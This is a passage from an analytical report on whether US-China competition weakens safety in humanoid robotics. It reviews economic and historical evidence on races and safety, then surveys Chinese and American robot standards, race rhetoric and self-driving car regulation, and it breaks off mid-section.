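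"Race to the Bottom: Competition and Quality in Science" examines 20,434 structures of proteins that nobody had solved before. It uses facts known in advance, such as the species and the number of earlier papers, to predict how often other scientists would cite each one. It then compares promising proteins (the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with obscure ones (the 10th). The promising proteins were about 60% more likely to attract competing teams. Scientists finished them roughly two and a half months sooner, and the structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. Laboratory heads who worked on both kinds did worse work on the promising ones.

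Important proteins might have lower-quality structures because they are harder to solve. Allowing for protein size reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, but size is a crude measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore added a comparison group, the publicly funded structural genomics consortia, which aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. The two groups did equally good work on obscure proteins, but the scientists racing for credit did worse on promising ones. Based on this comparison, competition lowered quality by an estimated 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average structure from the 50th percentile to about the 34th. It also shortened the work by more than four months.

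A survey experiment supports the same conclusion. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told some that a rival team was very probably doing the same work and the others that this was very unlikely. Those told to expect a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower, though the drop was 5–10% for the most substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment. If the answers are honest, most of the time saved did not come from cutting checks, but scientists may be reluctant to admit that they would skip them. Researchers in most of the other sciences surveyed gave similar answers.

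This is strong evidence that competitors work less carefully to finish sooner, and the consortia come close to showing what would happen without a race. It also weakens the argument that robotics companies have little reason to rush because no single firm will win the whole market. Losing a race to determine a protein's structure isn't ruinous either. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that the losing teams received 21% fewer citations, and that penalty was apparently enough to make people hurry.

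However, the competitors here were laboratories, not countries, and a poor structure injures nobody directly. Later teams usually redid the work and recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $2.3–6.6 billion since 1971. Robot makers can also correct a poor design later, but it may injure people before they do.

### A race game with money at stake

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for an experimental game about safe and unsafe development, and 340 finished. Two players raced each other for at least five rounds, after which the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps.

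In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both chose the safe option and 2 each if both chose the unsafe one. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. Whoever had gone furthest at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

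| Ceiling on the risk | Unsafe choices from the second round on | Expected earnings each if both are always safe | Expected earnings each if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

With a 10% ceiling, rushing was reasonable, because two players who always rushed could expect slightly more than two who never did. With a 90% ceiling, two players who rushed were both much worse off than two who stayed safe, yet people still rushed more than half the time. They may have done so because they feared the other player would rush. Against someone who always rushed, a player could expect 6.8 units by rushing and 5.4 by staying safe, which gave anyone who expected the other player to rush a small incentive to do the same. Good reason to trust the other player would have helped both far more than a warning about the risk.

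The evidence that players tend to copy an opponent's unsafe choice is weaker than the main analysis suggests. In that analysis, such a choice more than doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. But in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect was much smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may be due to reckless players being paired with each other.

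Every participant had an opponent, so the game can't show whether people would have been safer without one. In an experiment by Tiokhin and Derex (2019), which Hill and Stein cite, some participants had no rival. Participants gathered evidence before guessing an answer, and those with a rival gathered less evidence and guessed less accurately. Both games show that a race can make ordinary people hasty when a little money is at stake.

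### Chinese imports and injuries in American factories

Economists have also studied Chinese competition directly, though in ordinary manufacturing. McManus and Schaur (2016), in *The effects of import competition on worker health*, used the growth of Chinese imports between 1996 and 2007 as a natural experiment, because imports grew faster in some industries than in others for reasons that had little to do with the safety of any particular American factory. Injury rates rose in the American industries that competed with these imports. McManus and Schaur had expected this, especially at small firms, which imports hurt most.

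The likely reason is financial pressure rather than haste. Temple University's *Import penetration and workplace safety* (2025) describes research by Mao and colleagues, who propose that Chinese imports reduce American firms' sales growth and profits. Complying with safety rules is expensive, so firms with less money may spend less on compliance.

If this is right, trade that brings in money should make factories safer, and it apparently does. *Can Exports Be Pain Relievers* (Li and Liang, 2022) used other countries' decisions to open their markets as a source of extra demand for American goods. An additional $1,000 of exports per worker reduced the injury rate by 0.7%, or by the paper's estimate about 55,000 fewer injuries a year among manufacturing workers. The benefit was larger at workplaces that were already relatively safe. The effect of foreign trade on safety therefore seems to depend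 on whether it leaves a firm richer or poorer.

Over the same years, injuries and illnesses across the American private sector fell from around 6.3 million in 1991 to around 3 million in 2011, while import competition increased, according to Lai, Lu and Ng (2022). This is consistent with McManus and Schaur, because injuries can fall everywhere for other reasons but fall less in the industries that face the most competition. Similarly, rivalry may be making humanoids less safe than they would otherwise be, even if they injure fewer people per hour each year.

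These studies support the claim that competitive pressure makes companies less safe, but through thin profits rather than a race to be first. Chinese humanoid makers face that pressure, since many are losing money in a price war, and so would any American company that tried to match their prices. However, when a factory saves money on safety and one of its own workers is injured, it loses output and may pay compensation. A robot maker that saves money on a backup controller puts its customers' staff and visitors at risk, and it may pay even less of the cost of an injury.

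### Airlines before and after deregulation

Airlines sell to the people they put at risk, so in that respect they are a better match for robot makers. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and near-accidents, particularly among the smaller ones. Bad management could cause both low profits and accidents, but the correlation agrees with the evidence from factories.

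The United States also abruptly changed how much competition airlines faced. Until 1978, a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled fares and routes, so airlines had little scope to compete on price. Economists argued that they competed on service instead. As Rose explains elsewhere, people worried that the industry's good safety record had depended on this regulation and that price competition would damage it.

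The accident rate of American airlines was falling before Congress removed price controls in 1978, and it kept falling afterwards. Congress left the safety controls in place, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still certified aircraft, licensed pilots and could ground an airline. Aircraft and training were also improving, so accidents might have fallen faster without the added competition. But the record does show that an industry can become much more competitive and safer at the same time. This is compatible with Rose's finding, because struggling airlines can be more dangerous than healthy ones even as all of them become safer.

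A later study found a more complicated link between profits and safety. According to BYU, where he worked, Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that an airline's results departed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. This suggests that a company is most dangerous when it is close to its target and can just reach it by trimming costs. Madsen didn't think managers consciously traded safety for profit. If the same is true of robot makers, the risk may be greatest shortly before a delivery deadline or stock market listing that is still within reach, rather than when a company is plainly failing.

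Airlines also seldom advertise that they are safer than their competitors. The economist Savage notes that, in simple theory, airlines would offer different levels of safety to different customers, as hotels do with comfort. Market failures prevent this, so mainstream airlines offer similar levels of safety. This is a reason to expect less competition on safety among robot makers, especially since a theme park choosing between two humanoids has almost no accident data to compare, whereas airline passengers have decades of it.

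### Countries that compete on labour standards

Governments may respond to each other's rules. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards*, studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that countries tended to lower their labour standards when others did. The link was clearer in how well governments enforced their labour laws than in the laws themselves. An earlier version, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards*, covered 148 developing countries over 18 years and found the strongest competition where standards were already low.

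This is the most direct evidence that governments respond in kind, but it has three weaknesses. A common cause, such as a recession or a political fashion, could move countries' standards together without any competition. The correlation is also equally consistent with countries raising their standards in response to each other. Finally, the index measures workers' bargaining rights rather than their physical safety. Janz and Messerschmidt warn against treating the two as interchangeable, and quote a similar concession by Davies and Vadlamannati, who couldn't observe working conditions.

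Other economists are less convinced that there is a race to the bottom. Im and McLaren (2021) built a model in which stronger labour rights can only discourage foreign companies from investing. This assumption favours a race to the bottom, but globalisation could still either raise or lower standards in the model, because workers' rights also transfer income from the foreign company to local workers. They found no strong evidence of an effect in preliminary data.

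These findings apply only partly to robotics, because robot safety rules mostly concern products rather than factories. The distinction between law and enforcement applies best. A government that wanted to help its robot makers could leave every rule in place but inspect less or investigate accidents slowly. Comparing only the text of the two countries' rules would not reveal this.

### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

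The race to the Moon is the closest historical parallel to a technological contest between states, and it shows that such a contest can make governments value speed more. In April 1961, eight days after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his vice-president whether there was a space programme the United States could win. In May he committed the country to landing on the Moon by the end of the decade.

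On 27 January 1967, three American astronauts died in a fire during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Their cabin contained a lot of flammable material and was filled with pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure. The inner hatch opened inwards, so they couldn't get out. NASA hadn't classed the test as hazardous because the rocket had no fuel in it. NASA's review board thought an electrical fault was the most probable cause, but never identified the exact source of the spark. It also found many failures of design, workmanship and quality control. The manufacturer had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still to make, and engineers issued 623 more change orders after delivery.

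Unfinished work on that scale looks like the result of hurry, and the flight director Gene Kranz later recalled telling his staff that they had been too eager to keep to the schedule. But the board's findings covered engineering and management, and didn't list competition with the Soviet Union as a cause. NASA had also used pure oxygen in all its earlier crewed spacecraft because it made the cabin lighter and simpler. The success of those flights made a dangerous choice look safe, which can happen without competition.

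Three months later the Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 with the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov aboard, although all three attempts to fly the new craft without a crew had failed, one in an explosion on the launch pad. The Soviet programme hadn't put anyone in space for two years, while the Americans had completed ten crewed Gemini flights. Soyuz 1 developed faults soon after launch. On its return the main parachute stuck in its container and the reserve tangled, and Komarov was killed. The official inquiry concentrated on the parachute, and the state kept the inquiry's details secret. Evidence of pressure from political leaders comes mainly from diaries and memoirs that participants published decades later, so it is weaker than the evidence about the spacecraft's faults. Still, the decision to send a cosmonaut after three failed tests is hard to explain without some such pressure.

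Both countries then became more careful. NASA changed to a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen in the cabin on the launch pad, replaced flammable materials and fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds. Congress created an independent panel to advise on safety. Soviet engineers redesigned the parachute container and flew more uncrewed tests. Neither country flew another crew until October 1968. Despite a pause of about 21 months, the United States still won the race to the Moon in July 1969. But the two pauses happened to overlap, and NASA might have felt more pressure to resume if Soviet crews had been flying.

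Secrecy also kept the Americans from learning from a fatal Soviet accident. In 1961, a Soviet trainee burned to death in an oxygen-rich test chamber, and the Soviet Union didn't admit it until the 1980s. The news might not have saved the Apollo crew, since the Americans already had some warning from fires in their own test chambers.

The two accidents are consistent with the claim that rivals sacrifice safety for speed. They don't show that each country was copying the other's low standards, since neither could see much of the other's engineering. They also don't show that space flight would have been safer without the race. Official investigations found that schedule pressure contributed to the space shuttle losses of 1986 and 2003, when there was no significant space race.

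The parallel between spaceflight and robotics is strongest where a government sets a date or a target and its prestige depends on meeting it. It is weaker for a company that sells thousands of machines and can delay one model without attracting a national leader's attention. Another difference is that spacecraft carry trained volunteers, while humanoid robots are entering shops and parks among people who have not accepted such a risk.

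### Where safety held

Safety or quality fell in the protein laboratories, in factories facing imports and, if Rose is right, at the weaker airlines, but not in American aviation as a whole. Thin profits can't explain all of these results, because the protein scientists weren't short of money in any way that Hill and Stein measured, and the accident rate fell after 1978 even though American airlines had some very bad financial years.

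The visibility of failures seems to help only when someone penalizes them. Anyone can look up the quality scores in the Protein Data Bank, yet scientists still deposited poor structures because credit depended on being first. Plane crashes are also visible, but they lead to lawsuits, lost passengers and investigations. Videos of humanoid robots falling over will make manufacturers more careful only if buyers, courts or officials respond to them.

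The clearest difference between airlines and the space race is that airlines had a regulator that competition didn't weaken. The FAA could stop an airline from flying however many rivals it had. No one outside NASA or the Soviet programme had that power over a launch, and the organisation responsible for meeting the deadline also decided whether the craft was safe. In the United States, no agency certifies a humanoid's design before sale as the FAA certifies an airliner's. Airlines are only one favourable case, however, and the industry's mature technology and passengers' fear of crashing may also have helped keep flying safe.

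Nearly all the measurements are of competition between firms, laboratories or individuals. Governments were the rivals only in the studies of labour standards and the two accidents of 1967. The evidence that competition can reduce safety is therefore much better than the evidence that geopolitical competition does. A fair test for robots would copy Hill and Stein's use of the consortia by comparing the injury rates of makers that face similar commercial pressure but differ in how much their governments press them to beat the other country.

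## Robot safety rules in the United States and China

Airlines became safer under heavy competition while a regulator could still ground them. Rivalry between the United States and China might make robots more dangerous by weakening the regulators themselves. If so, there should be cases of officials loosening, delaying or declining to write safety rules and citing competition with the other country. A missing rule is weak evidence of this on its own, because governments also drop rules to save businesses money or fail to write them for lack of staff.

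If officials in either country said that safety rules must wait because of competition with the other, that would be strong evidence of a race to the bottom. The absence of such a statement is only weak evidence against one, because officials rarely have to explain why they did not write a rule.

### China's guidance and standards

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued its first guidance on humanoid robots in late 2023. According to *Humanoid Robots* (2024), a report to the US Congress by the staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the ministry identified humanoids as a key area of technological competition. It wanted China to have two or three globally leading humanoid companies by 2025 and to use humanoids at scale by 2027. Some news outlets made China look more hurried than it was by reporting a goal of "mass production" by 2025. *Humanoid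 Robots* argues that the Chinese phrase, 批量生产, here means making robots in batches instead of one at a time.

In July 2024 five Shanghai organisations, including a law society, an AI industry association and a state-backed robot innovation centre, published guidelines for governing humanoids. *China proposes guidelines for future humanoid development* (Oitzman, 2024) reports that the guidelines call for safety assessments, emergency response systems and international cooperation. They also ask that robots "safeguard human dignity", which inspectors can't measure. The guidelines aren't law, and no official safety standard for humanoids existed anywhere at the time.

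A technical standard is an agreed set of requirements and tests. Compliance is voluntary unless a law, contract or insurer requires it. In China, only national standards can be mandatory, while those issued by a ministry for one industry or by an association are voluntary. In April 2025, China approved the drafting of its first national standards for humanoid robots. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025), they cover how a robot perceives, plans, moves and carries out tasks.

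A month later a Beijing innovation centre published an association standard that grades humanoids on five levels, from simple pre-programmed actions to complete independence. The trade site Robotics & Automation News points out that the grade measures a robot's independence, not how much harm it could do. A slow 10 kg home companion and a machine that lifts 50 kg and runs at 15 km/h could both reach the top level. The site proposes a second scale for potential harm but expects no manufacturer to accept one voluntarily.

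China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) set up a committee on 26 December 2025 to write standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI. *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that the committee has 76 members. More than half come from companies, all of them Chinese-owned. The ministry's chief engineer is chairman, and the vice-chairmen include the founder of Unitree and a co-founder of AgiBot, the industry's two largest makers.

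On 28 February 2026 the committee released the Humanoid Robot and Embodied Intelligence Standard System (2026 Edition), or HEIS 2026, a plan for a family of standards in six parts. Huanqiu's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026) describes the parts as follows.

| Part | What its standards are to cover |
|---|---|
| Foundations | general norms that apply to all the other parts |
| Brain-like and intelligent computing | AI models, and data from collection to use |
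| Limbs and components | torsos, arms, legs, hands, sensors and motors |
| Complete machines and systems | whole robots and the fit between hardware and software |
| Applications | development, operation and maintenance in particular settings |
| Safety and ethics | safety and compliance throughout a robot's life |

Most of these standards don't exist yet. At the launch the committee listed 52 it considered urgent, including some on safety. In July the ministry asked for comments on planned industry standards, including requirements for humanoids in appliance factories and in electrical substations, where wheeled robots can't reach about 30% of the inspection points (Tang, *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots*, 2026). In August it published a draft guideline for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, on subjects from performance testing to safety governance. Comments closed on 23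 September (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

In August 2026, Yin Chengxin, who runs development planning in the committee's secretariat, told a Chinese electronics newspaper that work on several mandatory national standards had begun but was only at the research stage (Yang, 2026). The committee also plans mandatory "red line" standards, an accident database and safety checks before robots can enter the market. Some accounts in English present HEIS 2026 as if it were already in force. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* describes manufacturers exporting robots certified under HEIS 2026, and Robotics & Automation News writes that it "mandates" emergency stops and limits on force.

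A separate official document supports Yin's account. On 27 June 2026 the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) commissioned 29 mandatory national standards. Their subjects include AI agents, electric wheelchairs, woodworking machines and hedge trimmers, but not humanoids, though another batch may include them. The standards in this batch are due in 8 to 18 months, so a mandatory humanoid standard commissioned in January 2027 on the longest schedule would be due in July 2028. Until such a standard exists, humanoids fall under general law, such as the Product Quality Law's ban on products that pose unreasonable dangers to people.

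What any mandatory standard requires will matter as much as when it is introduced. Robotics & Automation News gives "freezing in place" as an example of the safe state a robot should enter after a failure, but a two-legged robot that freezes mid-step falls over.

China has moved faster on traceability. In June 2026 the standards committee led the launch of a platform that gives each humanoid an identity and tracks it from manufacture to recycling, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). The newspaper issue that carried Yang's interview reported that more than 28,000 robots had identities by mid-August. An identity can connect a fault in one robot to others from the same batch, though it doesn't prevent an accident.

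### Defence-linked members of the committee

Some American analysts see a military purpose in the committee. The ministry first published a proposed list of 65 names (TechNode, *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee*, November 2025). *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem* (Cheung, 2025) examined that list and concluded that the committee's process for writing standards would make humanoids "dual-use by design", meaning usable for both civilian and military purposes.

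The clearest defence link Cheung found is a member from the 43rd Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that supplies the Chinese military with command and electronic warfare systems. Three members came from universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, and one from another university with a history of military research. Four more worked for SenseTime, Huawei, ZTE and China Mobile, which the US government restricts or has labelled as military-linked. Cheung also identified two specialists in cryptography and industrial security and one member from the Ministry of Emergency Management.

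All 12 of these people are on the final list of 76 members, which SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives in English. The list also includes a member Cheung didn't mention, from the Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons. The links are real, but they don't fully support Cheung's conclusion, because Chinese universities with defence work also do much of the country's civilian robotics research. Cheung also cites no humanoid standard that contains a military requirement, and he places the emergency ministry's institute under the People's Armed Police, although the ministry is a civilian body.

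Even if Cheung is right, military influence wouldn't necessarily make robots less physically safe. An army that wants robots to keep working under jamming might ask for sturdier controllers, which would also help in a factory. The more immediate effect may be on trust, because American officials who see the committee as a military body are less likely to accept its safety tests.

### The drive to deploy

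While the committee plans its standards, the government is pushing robots into workplaces. Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026) dates the start of the national deployment drive to 3 June. Ten provinces must each find at least 20 uses for humanoids or other embodied AI, and each central state-owned company must find at least ten. The provinces alone would propose at least 200 uses, twice the 100 that the government wants to select.

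Trivium China describes the goal as 10,000 robots deployed by the end of the year, whereas Cheung's later essay for the Wilson Center refers to "tens of thousands". Gasgoo's *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development* describes it as the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of 10,000, which is different from having 10,000 in use. The schedule is short, and Tian reports in *China fast-tracks humanoid robots and embodied AI industry under nationwide programme* that participants had to submit plans by the end of June and must report progress by the end of November.

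The Beijing Municipal Government's planning form for the drive, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, has columns for the task, its technical requirements, the partners and the number of robots to deploy by November 2026, but none for safety. In its worked example, a robot plugs test leads carrying several hundred volts into battery packs. The robot must recognise connectors with at least 98% accuracy, place the plug within half a millimetre, finish within 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time.

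A robot that barely met those targets would make 240 connections an hour and fail at two or three of them. The failures might be harmless, but the example doesn't specify what the robot should do after one, or how far away people should stand. Participants in the drive are asked to evaluate safety, and a careful factory operator would cover these points in its own risk assessment. The task also exposes human workers to electrical arcs, so a reliable robot would make the job safer.

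China's real-world training drive comes close to a decision to deploy robots before the rules are ready, but officials haven't given the United States as the reason for it. PolicyCN's *Real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* attributes the drive to the industry's shortage of operating data and its unproven commercial value, problems China would have even without an American rival.

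### The United States

American robot safety depends mainly on a voluntary standard and two general laws. The trade association A3 published the standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, in October 2025. It is 403 pages long, up from 162 in the 2012 edition, according to Robot Today. It adopts the international standard for industrial robots with some American additions, states requirements for safety-related control systems more explicitly, and treats cyberattacks as a safety risk.

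The standard also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because safety depends on the task as well as the machine. An arm that can safely hand someone a sponge may be dangerous when it hands over a knife. This approach suits a robot with one job, but a humanoid's selling point is that it can change jobs, and each new job would need a new assessment. The standard also wasn't written for robots that can fall over. Robot Today describes a separate, voluntary technical report, R15.108, which gives a method for analysing the hazards of legged and balancing robots.

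The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on broader rules, such as those on guarding machinery, and on the general duty clause of the 1970 law that created it. Under this clause, employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation, OSHA must show four things:

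1. The employer failed to keep the workplace free of a hazard.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was causing, or likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
4. The employer had a feasible way to remove or reduce it.

A voluntary standard can help with the second and fourth of these. If R15.108 describes the danger of a falling humanoid and ways to reduce it, an employer can hardly claim that the danger was unknown. However, OSHA has to argue each case, usually after something has gone wrong, and the clause binds the employer, not the robot's maker. In 2025 the maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550, slightly more than the $16,000 launch price of Unitree's G1 humanoid.

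The Consumer Product Safety Commission covers robots that people buy for their homes. It can seek recalls, ban dangerous products and set mandatory standards where voluntary ones are inadequate, but it doesn't generally approve products before sale. Companies must promptly report dangerous defects to it. President Trump dismissed three of its five commissioners in May 2025, and the Supreme Court allowed the dismissals to take effect while the legal dispute continued. A fourth commissioner left in August, leaving only the acting chairman, Peter Feldman. The law normally requires a quorum of at least two, so a company could have challenged any new standard that Feldman issued alone.

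The dispute over the dismissals was about the president's power over independent agencies, not robots or China. Under Feldman, the commission has advertised its enforcement against dangerous Chinese products. Here, rivalry gives an agency a reason to be stricter, at least with imports.

If a humanoid robot that a shop rents to greet customers knocks one of them over, the accident may fall outside the authority of both OSHA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. OSHA has no role because the customer isn't an employee, and the robot probably isn't a consumer product. The customer can still sue, but only after being injured.

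The federal government has no national robotics strategy that would fill these gaps. Politico reported in December 2025 that the Trump administration was considering an executive order on robotics, and that Congress had left a proposed national robotics commission out of the annual defence bill. After China began its deployment drive in June 2026, Cheung was still asking the White House to create a strategy. Federal restrictions on foreign-made robots address national security, so they don't fill the gaps either.

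Neither the United States nor China appears to have a binding safety rule written specifically for humanoids. The simplest form of a race to the bottom, in which governments relax such rules to compete, therefore cannot be observed.

Foreign competition has had a clearer effect on US policy toward AI than on its policy toward robots. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, citing the race with foreign adversaries as one reason. The order targeted laws on AI systems in general, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and did not affect OSHA or the Consumer Product Safety Commission. If a state later passes a law on the AI inside robots, the Justice Department might challenge that law too.

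Drones are a closer comparison because, like robots, they can hit people. In June 2025 Trump issued an order on American "drone dominance", which Cheung offers as a model for robotics. The order directed the Federal Aviation Administration to write a rule for routine flights beyond the operator's sight, which until then had needed individual waivers. This makes flying easier in the name of American leadership, but it doesn't clearly make it less safe, because a general rule can contain stricter requirements than a waiver. The effect of a similar order for robots on safety would also depend on both what it allowed and what it required.

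The United States has also deregulated for reasons other than competition with China. A January 2025 executive order told agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one, largely to reduce costs. The order makes a new federal standard for humanoids less likely, and would do so even without Chinese competition.

### What people ask for when they invoke the race

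In March 2026, executives from companies including Scale AI and Boston Dynamics warned a House subcommittee on cybersecurity about Chinese humanoids. They said that Unitree's robots had gone in a year from struggling with basic coordinated movements to doing backflips at China's Lunar New Year gala, and that Chinese humanoid companies outnumbered American ones by about five to one at a Las Vegas trade show (Kumar, 2026, *US flags China's humanoid robot surge. Why is Washington worried?*). In May, Ambrose (2026) argued in *Former NASA Robotics Chief* that the United States was building impressive robots that were too inflexible for real factories. These two sources and Cheung's essay contain the following proposals.

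| Who | What they want from government | What they want on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Executives at the hearing (Kumar) | wider export controls on AI chips, security reviews of Chinese robot firms, limits on federal purchases, more domestic manufacturing | no request reported |
| Cheung | a national strategy, federal agencies as early customers, shared test sites, payment for results | safety requirements in the strategy and safety among the results that earn payment |
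| Ambrose | a tax incentive for using robots, advisers for smaller manufacturers, federal interoperability standards | standards that let manufacturers combine robots safely |

None of them asks for weaker safety rules. They want customers, subsidies and protection from Chinese competitors. Kumar's account of the hearing summarises another newspaper's report, so it could omit a passing complaint about regulation. But American humanoid makers have little reason to complain, because no federal rule on humanoids restricts them. Their requests might change if Congress proposed one.

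Talk of a US-China race can still affect safety indirectly. Ambrose predicts that the country that defines "good enough to deploy at scale" will set the terms for manufacturing. He is writing about flexibility and return on investment, but a government that adopted this slogan would also have to decide how safe is good enough, and would be under pressure to decide quickly.

Chinese officials talk about competition just as openly. Guo, Zhang and Ji (2026), in an article for the state news agency Xinhua, quote Xi Jinping's call to seize the commanding heights of international competition through emerging industries. Yin told Yang that China could reshape global competition in humanoids and should turn its own solutions into international standards. He also wanted standards to keep up with a technology that changes monthly and sometimes weekly. But he also promised to speed up mandatory standards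 on product safety, data privacy and the ethics of algorithms.

### The argument over race rhetoric

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, has argued that talk of an AI race is itself dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and Stephen Cave warned that such talk could do harm even if nobody was racing, by making each side feel less secure, encouraging developers to neglect safety, and making cooperation look naive. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he disputed the claim that the United States and China are in a winner-takes-all race to superintelligence. He argued that there was little evidence of such a race on the Chinese side and that people were using the claim to argue against regulation.

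The United States and China are real competitors in robotics. China has production targets and state customers for its robots and accounts for nearly all the world's humanoid shipments, and its leaders describe the industry as an international competition. American companies can lose orders to Chinese ones such as Unitree. Ó hÉigeartaigh's factual criticism therefore doesn't apply well to robots, because it concerned a superintelligence project that he thought the Chinese state wasn't pursuing.

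His warning about the effects of the language does apply to robotics, because a country can compete for sales without treating every Chinese advance as a national defeat. The mistranslated target of 2023 is a small example, since an American reader who believed that China had ordered mass production within two years would have had a reason to hurry that the original text didn't give. So far, however, the rhetoric on robots has mostly led to demands for trade barriers and public money.

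### Race, industrial policy or slow government

Neither the United States nor China has a binding safety rule for humanoids, although both governments care intensely about them. A race to the bottom would explain this, but it should also slow safety work as competition intensifies, and China's safety work has sped up. Between April 2025 and August 2026, as shipments multiplied, China approved its first humanoid standards for drafting, set up a committee with a working group on safety and began research on mandatory rules. The United States published a longer and more explicit robot standard in the same period, though a trade association wrote it.

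Industrial policy explains the Chinese record better. *Nation sets standards to propel humanoid robot industry toward mass production* (Ma, 2026) reports that officials at the committee's July 2026 meeting presented standards as a foundation for large-scale commercialisation. Yin listed shared connectors, common data formats and lower costs among the benefits. A standard can also help domestic companies against foreign ones. As Robotics & Automation News notes, China can't openly reject a foreign robot that meets its standard without breaking trade rules, but it can make compliance slow and expensive to prove, or base the standard on technology that Chinese companies have patented.

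Standards that serve industrial policy can still protect people. A government that hopes to put robots in every workplace has reason to fear a widely seen accident. The risk is that the standards committee will leave safety until later, because its member companies gain more from a shared connector than from a demanding fall test. If the standards on parts and performance come out years before those on stopping and falling, industrial policy will have delayed safety even though no one opposed it.

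Shaoshan Liu argues in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) that robots may spread faster than public institutions can notice their effects and respond. He distinguishes between delays in seeing what is happening, in acting on it, and in helping those who lose out. He is mainly concerned with jobs, and wants large users of robots to report what they deploy and which tasks change. Liu works at a Shenzhen research institute that has a member on the Chinese standards committee, but he is frank about the limits of HEIS 2026, which doesn't require regular reporting of where robots are in use.

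Liu's definition of a government response is also useful for safety. It requires a government to change an enforceable duty, open a formal review or deliver material help, so public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. By that measure, the 2023 guidance, HEIS 2026 and the August 2026 draft don't end the delay on humanoid safety. An accident database would help governments see injuries sooner, but ending the delay in acting on them would take a mandatory standard.

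Slow government also explains the gap outside the two countries. The international standard for robots that balance is still a draft, and the European Union's new machinery law, which applies from January 2027, covers machines in general. Rivalry within the Chinese bureaucracy may cause some of the delay there. SESEC expects the new committee to complicate the competition between two other Chinese bodies that write AI standards.

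The lag Liu describes depends on how fast robots spread as well as how fast officials write rules, but Liu does not discuss whether competition between countries affects either. A government could write rules at its usual pace and still leave people less protected if it sped up deployment. China's June drive does roughly this, setting a deadline in months for putting robots to work while mandatory safety standards are still at the research stage. It is unclear how much the wish to beat the United States influenced that deadline, because the published reasons are commercial. The United States has no such drive, though Cheung wants the government to become an early customer and set its own deployment goals. If Washington follows that advice because China did it first, the two countries will be competing over how quickly they deploy robots, without either having had to relax a safety rule.

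## Self-driving cars under the same rivalry

Self-driving cars are also embodied AI, and they travel at speed among people who never agreed to the risk. Companies in both the United States and China already carry passengers in cars with no driver, and American crash records for self-driving cars go back much further than any records available for humanoid robots. If the rivalry makes regulators accept less safety, the effect should be visible in this industry.

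Cars are still an imperfect guide to humanoids. Driving is a single task on roads with lanes and signals, while a humanoid is meant to do many tasks. A car in trouble can usually brake and stay upright, but a humanoid may fall. Both governments had also regulated cars for decades before anyone automated them, whereas neither has a binding rule written for humanoids. Cars can therefore show how rivalry affects an established regulator, but not what it does where there is hardly any regulator.

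Engineers grade automation by level. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must always watch the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but needs a person in the driver's seat who can take over when asked. A Level 4 car needs no supervision within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city. Robotaxis are Level 4, and nearly all the automation available to private buyers is Level 2.

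### Washington's appeal to a race

In April 2025 the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, gave the rivalry as a reason for changing how the government regulates automated cars. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Automated Vehicle Framework* (2025) quotes him as saying that the country is "in a race with China" over innovation and that a great deal depends on the result. He promised both to "slash red tape" and to prioritise safety.

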